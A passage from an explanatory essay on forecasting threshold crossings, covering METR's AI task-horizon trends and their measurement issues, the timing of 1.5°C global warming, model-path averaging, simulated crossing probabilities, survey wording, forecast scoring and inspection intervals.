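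The comparison of errors favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. With horizons measured in minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds about 190 to the total squared error, while predicting zero for GPT-2's two-second horizon adds about 0.001. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons happened to lie close to a straight line. Ge and colleagues note that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

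Later models have ruled out that curve. METR's estimates at the time were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes in early June. A logistic curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling, so its ceiling would be about 3 hours 20 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had passed this before the paper appeared, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes (discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). The 27 hours of November 2026 is eight times the ceiling.

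Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and reasoning, each with its own logistic curve. They estimated that base models stopped accelerating in November 2024 and that reasoning would stop accelerating on 6 June 2026. Five months after that date, METR still found horizons doubling every 3.6 months. This is evidence against an early plateau, though a gradual slowdown might take longer to show.

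The mechanism behind this model is still plausible. Ge and colleagues prove that several technologies that mature one after another can together produce growth that looks exponential, followed by a plateau after the last one matures. On a logarithmic scale, growth from a fixed set of such technologies can only slow down, because each one's growth rate falls as it approaches its ceiling. Under this model, the speed-up since 2024 must therefore have come from a new technology, such as reasoning. Extrapolating the trend also assumes that researchers will keep finding new technologies in time.

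### Curves that become infinite on a finite date

Growth could instead keep speeding up. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. Let the first doubling take d months and each later one take r times as long as the one before, with r below 1. The time needed for n doublings is:

t = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

As n grows, this approaches d/(1 − r). If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 36 months. The table shows the wait starting from a horizon of 27 hours.

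| Horizon to reach | Steady doubling (months) | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 9.5 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| One working year | 22 | 17 | 15 |
| 100 working years | 46 | 27 | 21 |
| A million working years | 94 | 34 | 24 |
| Infinite | never | 36 | 24 |

On the accelerating curves, the choice among distant thresholds hardly affects the forecast date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, raising the threshold from 100 working years to a million delays the date by seven months, compared with four years under steady doubling. A forecaster who accepts such a curve therefore doesn't need to know which horizon an automated coder requires. An infinite horizon would mean that length no longer makes a task harder for the AI.

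But the date now depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. Changing the reduction from 10% to 15% makes the horizon infinite a year earlier, yet the two curves differ by less than two weeks at the one-month threshold, too little to tell them apart with the data available by then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that people strongly disagree about how much growth will accelerate in this way, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

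METR tested one curve of this kind, a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. It found that an exponential fits the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better, but this rejects only a very strong acceleration. A curve in which each doubling takes 10% or 15% less time than the last is much closer to an exponential and could easily have gone unnoticed. The shorter doubling times since 2024 are compatible with either continuing acceleration or a single jump to a new steady rate.

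### Does the scale matter?

Some critics doubt that any measure of AI capability can show how fast capability is growing. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims about the rate of growth require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. A higher score may show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

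A quantity crosses a threshold on the same day whatever scale it is plotted on. If the horizon passes 167 hours on a certain day, its logarithm passes the logarithm of 167 that day. But the choice of scale can change a forecast, because most forecasters extrapolate straight lines, and a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. The table shows straight lines extended on three scales, each through the same two readings, one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026.

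| Scale | Further time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Hours | 9 years |
| Logarithm of hours | 11 months |
| One divided by hours | 3 weeks |

Two readings alone give no reason to prefer one scale over another. On the longer record, METR found that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. This is an empirical reason to forecast horizons on that scale, and it holds even if Lewis is right that equal steps on the scale aren't equal steps in capability. His objection is a stronger argument against claims that AI is "improving exponentially" in general, or that a given horizon must bring a given economic effect.

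Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. Using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, they estimated each task's difficulty from which systems could complete it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

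This affects the earlier trend less than it might have. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to METR's chart, they were almost identical to METR's values (R² = 0.996). So the exponential trend in METR's horizons is also close to a straight-line trend in an ability score that doesn't assume difficulty rises evenly with the time humans take.

The crossing is hard to forecast because nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises with length for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between 27 and 167 hours, a small improvement in AI could move the horizon across that whole range, and the crossing would come early. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall even while AI keeps improving at the same pace.

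### Errors in the human times

Horizons also depend on how accurately METR measured the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for failed attempts, tasks that few people attempted, and tasks whose length was only estimated. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

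A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date of crossing a fixed 167-hour threshold by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the date by only one or two months, but it would matter more for a threshold several years away.

METR (2026) describes another bias, in which noise in the task lengths probably makes the 50% horizons of the most capable models look too long. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by about 30%, which would delay the crossing by two months at the fast rate, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

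METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

It may also be hard to tell when a model crosses the one-month threshold. The longest tasks in the original suite took 30 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newer suite has longer tasks, but most of the figures for how long they take people are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Timing two people on each of 50 one-month tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's full-time work. METR also doesn't measure every model, so it might miss the first one to cross the threshold.

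### Horizons in everyday work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which most jobs lack. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on how AI performs on their employees' real tasks. Naam finds that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

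The 33-fold gap is five doublings. If horizons for real tasks grew as fast as METR's, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon would reach one month of work around September 2029 at the fast rate and in early 2032 at the slow one. Naam argues that it is growing much more slowly than that. His evidence for OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, which is too short to establish a trend.

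The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That puts OpenAI's internal 50% horizon at around two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The difference is still large, but at the fast rate it amounts to a delay of about a year.

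An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of the tasks that employees give to AI were impossible, or too poorly described for anyone to complete, no system could succeed at 80% of them, so the 80% horizon would be zero. Naam acknowledges that critics have raised this problem. They have also objected that his comparison used horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than direct METR measurements.

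Performance varies widely between kinds of work, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. A single horizon for "AI research" would average over these differences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company's system could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 50% horizon of a few hours, because a system can complete some tasks far longer than its horizon.

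METR has also begun to test work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier and now rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", although it still wouldn't use the model's designs.

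These ratings show that models are getting better at the task, but they can't be used to predict when a model will do it well. They only rank models, so a forecaster has no measured distance to a threshold and no drift to divide it by. METR also has only a few such tasks. A forecaster who uses the software trend to predict when AI will take over research is assuming that judgment improves at the same rate as coding, which nobody has yet been able to measure.

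## How should a threshold-crossing forecast be stated and updated?

A crossing forecast should give the probability of crossing by each of several dates, and the probability of never crossing. The table gives these probabilities for the falling price from the earlier sections, where the threshold is a third of the present price.

| Crossing | Drift known | Drift estimated from five years of data |
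|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 5% | 13% |
| Within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Within 20 years | 94% | 77% |
| Within 50 years | almost 100% | 89% |
| Never | 0% | 5% |

Both forecasts have a median of ten years, but the mean is 11 years in the first case and infinite in the second. Quantiles are safer than a mean because they don't depend on how late the latest crossings are. The second forecast could be stated as an even chance of crossing within ten years, a three-in-four chance within 19, and a 5% chance of never crossing. If the chance of never crossing exceeds 50%, there is no median either, but the probability of crossing by a given date can still be given.

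### Which crossing?

The forecast also has to define what counts as a crossing. With the drift known, the price has a 50% chance of touching the buyer's level within ten years, a 42% chance of being below it in year ten, and a 33% chance of having dropped below it for good by then. The last figure comes from subtracting the second term of the first-passage formula from the first instead of adding it. On average, the lasting crossing comes after 13.2 years, 2.2 years later than the first touch.

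The lasting crossing matters most to a manufacturer building a factory that is profitable only while the price stays low. Nobody can know on the day of a crossing whether it will last, because the price could later rise back above the threshold.

### Global warming of 1.5°C

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, uses 20-year averages to judge whether the world has reached a given level of warming, and warns that a single year above that level isn't enough. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds 1.5°C, so if that period is 2021–2040, the crossing date is 2030. Under this definition, measurements alone can't confirm the crossing until about ten years after it happens.

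| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First 12 months in a row at or above 1.5°C | completed in June 2024 |
| First calendar year above 1.5°C | 2024 |
| Long-term average above 1.5°C | 2028 to 2031 (projections) |
| First month above 2°C | November 2026 |
| Long-term average above 2°C | 2042 (projection) |

The global average first exceeded 1.5°C above the baseline for a full year in 2024, when it reached 1.6°C, but it fell to 1.47°C in 2025, according to Scientific American. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that 2026 is virtually certain to be the second year above 1.5°C. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) reports that November 2026 reached 2.05°C, partly because of a strong El Niño.

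Two studies from 2025 examined what the first year above a warming level implies about the long-term average. In one of them, *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within*, Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler looked at levels the world has already passed. For each level from 0.6°C to 1.0°C, the first year above it fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached that level. The same happened at 1.5°C in all 26 climate models they ran with intermediate emissions, and in about three quarters of models with stringent cuts. The result depends on the ratio of drift to noise. At the recent warming rate of 0.026°C a year, a year that is 0.1°C above the trend is only about four years ahead of it. If the rate fell to 0.005°C a year, the same year would be 20 years ahead, and the probability that the first year above a level falls within the 20-year period would drop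 to about 50%.

Despite this near-certainty, the date remains uncertain. A 20-year period that contains 2024 could have started between 2005 and 2024, so its midpoint could be anywhere from about 2015 to 2034.

*Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris* (Cannon, 2025) used a stricter test and found that when a simulation first produced 12 warm months in a row, the 20-year average centred on that date had usually already passed 1.5°C. The magazine Eos gives Cannon's probability as 76% and Bevacqua's as more than 99%, and much of the gap arises because the two estimates are for different events. Cannon warns that the comparison fails if the recent warmth had causes that the models leave out, such as the 2022 Tonga eruption or cleaner shipping fuel. Before he took the 12 warm months into account, his model projections had a median crossing date of 2031 and a 5% to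 95% range of 2021 to 2047.

The range is so wide because both the current level of warming and its rate are uncertain, and the uncertainty in the level matters more. Bevacqua and colleagues cite an estimate that human-caused warming had reached 1.31°C in 2023. At 0.026°C a year, it would reach 1.5°C around 2030 or 2031. Varying the rate over its uncertainty range, 0.02 to 0.04°C a year, gives dates from 2028 to 2033. Varying the 2023 level over its range, 1.1 to 1.7°C, gives dates from 2016 to 2039.

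The latest projections are a little earlier. *Global warming less than 1.5 °C is already a thing of the* (ten Brinke, 2026) describes one study that projects the crossing in 2029 and another that projects it by 2028. The second extrapolates a warming rate of 0.40°C per decade since 2011, compared with 0.18°C before. The exceptional heat of 2024 and 2025 raised the estimate of the recent rate, so part of the apparent acceleration may be temporary.

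Some official forecasts already state probabilities by date. The World Meteorological Organization's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (May 2026) gave a 91% chance of at least one year above 1.5°C in 2026–2030 and a 75% chance that the five-year average would exceed 1.5°C. It put the chance of any single year above 2°C at less than 1%. November's 2.05°C doesn't count against that last forecast, because it was for whole years.

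In 2021, the IPCC made its forecast conditional on emissions. It rated a crossing of 1.5°C between 2021 and 2040 as very likely with very high emissions, likely with intermediate emissions and more likely than not with very low emissions. It did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so readers can't combine these ratings into one probability without judging for themselves how likely each scenario is. In the very low scenario, the temperature more likely than not falls back below 1.5°C toward the end of the century, so even a crossing by the 20-year average may be temporary. The UN Environment Programme now plans for such an "overshoot, peak and decline", and Eos reports that a return to 1.5°C this century is realistic only if peak warming stays below 1.8°C.

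### The average path crosses on a different date

Forecasters with many simulated paths often average them and report when the average crosses the threshold. Victor de la Peña and four co-authors tested this shortcut in *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop on Computer, Earth and Space* (Way and Naud, 2011), using rainfall projections from 19 climate models to ask when rainfall in two regions would first fall to a given level.

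| Estimate | Mediterranean | US Southwest |
|---|---|---|
| Date the average path crosses | 2035 | 2018 |
| Mean of the models' crossing dates | 2010 | infinite |
| Median of the models' crossing dates | 2018 | 2011 |

Averaging the models cancels out their individual dry and wet years, so the average path is smoother than any real climate and reaches the threshold later than most of the individual paths. In the Southwest, three of the 19 paths never crossed, which makes the mean crossing time infinite. The median is still 2011, and a forecaster could add that 16% of the models showed no crossing before the simulations ended.

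De la Peña and his co-authors prove that if each model is equally likely to be right, the mean of the models' crossing dates has a smaller squared error than the date when the average path crosses the threshold. They also point out that drought had already begun in the Southwest, but that is a single outcome. Their definition can count one dry year as a crossing, so the average path may be more relevant for someone who wants to know when the region's long-term climate will become drier.

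The average path can also cross the threshold earlier than the mean crossing time. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and the logarithm of a price falls by 0.05 a year in one and 0.15 in the other. Ignoring shocks, the price reaches a third of its present level after 22 years or 7.3 years, a mean of 14.6. On the average path, the logarithm falls by 0.10 a year and the price reaches that level after 11 years. Weather forecasts lose their value once their error passes a limit. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth*, distinguish the time when the average error passes that limit from the average time when individual errors do.

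### Crossing probabilities from simulated paths

If no formula fits, a forecaster can simulate. Each run draws a drift from the range of plausible values, adds random shocks year by year, and records the first year the path is past the threshold. The forecast for each year is the share of runs that have crossed by then. Runs that end without crossing stay in the total as "not yet". With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

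Each run must keep the same drift throughout. If the program draws a new drift every year, the errors cancel out and long waits seem less likely than they are. For the price with five years of data, this mistake lowers the estimated chance of a wait longer than 20 years from 23% to 7%.

A more common mistake is to combine the probabilities of being past the threshold in each year as if the years were independent. For the price with a known drift, these probabilities rise from almost zero in year one to 42% in year ten. Multiplying the yearly chances of not being past the threshold and subtracting the result from one gives a 78% chance of at least one yearly reading below the buyer's level within ten years. The correct figure is about 45%. A price that is too high this year will probably still be too high next year, so the ten readings are far from independent.

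Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove that separate yearly distributions can't determine the chance of crossing a threshold during a period of several years. In the price example, the same yearly probabilities are compatible with any chance from 42%, if the years move together perfectly, to 100%, if they offset one another. They also surveyed general-purpose AI models that forecast time series and found that two thirds produce only single values or separate distributions for each step. Users of those models must add an assumption about how the years are related. *Data-based analysis confirms*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a climate study that does this explicitly, with crossing probabilities that allow for the climate's tendency to stay unusually warm or cold for long periods.

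### The wording of the question

Forecasts based on people's judgment depend on how the question is asked. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked some researchers for the number of years until the probability reached 50%, and the median answer was 40 years. They asked others for the probability within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. If the two groups' answers had been consistent, the second median would have been near 50%.

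Asking for the probability by a fixed year produced later forecasts than asking for the year at a fixed probability. Neither form is known to be more accurate, so a survey that uses only one has a bias of unknown size. Grace's team used both forms, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They repeated this in their 2023 survey. But the type of curve they fitted always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a chance that the threshold is never crossed. A survey could ask for that probability directly.

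The description of the event matters even more. In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for human-level machines and for full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

### Updating the forecast

A forecaster who can see the path should update the remaining distance and, unless the drift was known in advance, the drift as well. Suppose the logarithm of a price fell by an estimated 0.10 a year over five years of data, and a forecast made at that point put the crossing 11 years ahead. Over the next five years, the logarithm falls by 0.25 instead of 0.50. The greater remaining distance alone moves the crossing to 13.5 years after the forecast. The ten-year record also lowers the estimated drift to 0.075 a year, which moves the crossing to 16.3 years after the forecast.

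A forecast should change much less after a temporary shock. Much of the heat of 2026 comes from El Niño and will fade, so it should move the expected date of the long-term crossing only slightly.

### Scoring before the event has happened

A forecast that gives the probability of a crossing by each of several dates can be scored as those dates pass, even if the crossing has not happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For crossing times, Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend an integrated version, which averages this score over every date in the forecast. If one forecaster gave a 5% chance of a crossing within five years, another gave 30%, and five years pass without one, their scores for year five are 0.0025 and 0.09. The first forecaster has the better score, but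 a single case is weak evidence, because an event with a 30% chance usually does not happen.

Leaving out unresolved cases would make good forecasts look bad. Suppose many prices follow the example exactly, and an evaluator checks them after ten years. Half have crossed, and the median crossing time among those is 7.4 years. An evaluator who counted only those would conclude that the forecast median of ten years was too late, although it was correct.

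A forecaster can also check the forecast before any crossing by comparing each year's value with the range forecast for that year, as Farmer and Lafond did in their hindcasts of technology costs. This tests the drift and volatility, but it can't test an assumed stopping event that has not occurred.

### Lead times and checks

The most useful probability for a decision is often the chance that the crossing happens before preparations are complete. For a buyer who needs five years to prepare for the cheaper product, this is the 5% chance that the price crosses the threshold within five years. The chance is 13% if the drift is estimated from only five years of data. The median crossing time of ten years makes the decision look less urgent than it may be.

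Waiting a year to start preparing means being ready in year six at the earliest. With a known drift, the chance of a crossing by then is 12%, so the delay raises the chance of being caught unprepared by about seven percentage points. The delay is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds about 7% of the loss from being caught unprepared.

The same reasoning determines how often to check a quantity nearing a limit. Suppose a machine part wears by 0.10 units a year on average, with a volatility of 0.15, and fails when its wear reaches a limit. An engineer wants at most a 5% chance that the part fails before the next inspection.

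| Distance to the limit | Mean time to failure | Longest interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 11 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.69 | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.41 | 4.1 years | 13 months |
| 0.18 | 1.8 years | 3.5 months |

Checks need to become more frequent as the trend nears the limit, because a fixed schedule would mean too many early on and too few near the end. Close to the limit, shocks matter more than drift, and the safe interval between checks shrinks roughly with the square of the distance to the limit. Halving that distance therefore calls for checks about four times as often.

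The interval between checks must also leave time to act. If a replacement takes six months to arrive, an engineer who finds the part 0.41 from its limit should check again within seven months, not 13. At a distance of 0.18, the engineer should order the replacement without waiting for another check, and even then there is an 18% chance that the part will fail before the replacement arrives.
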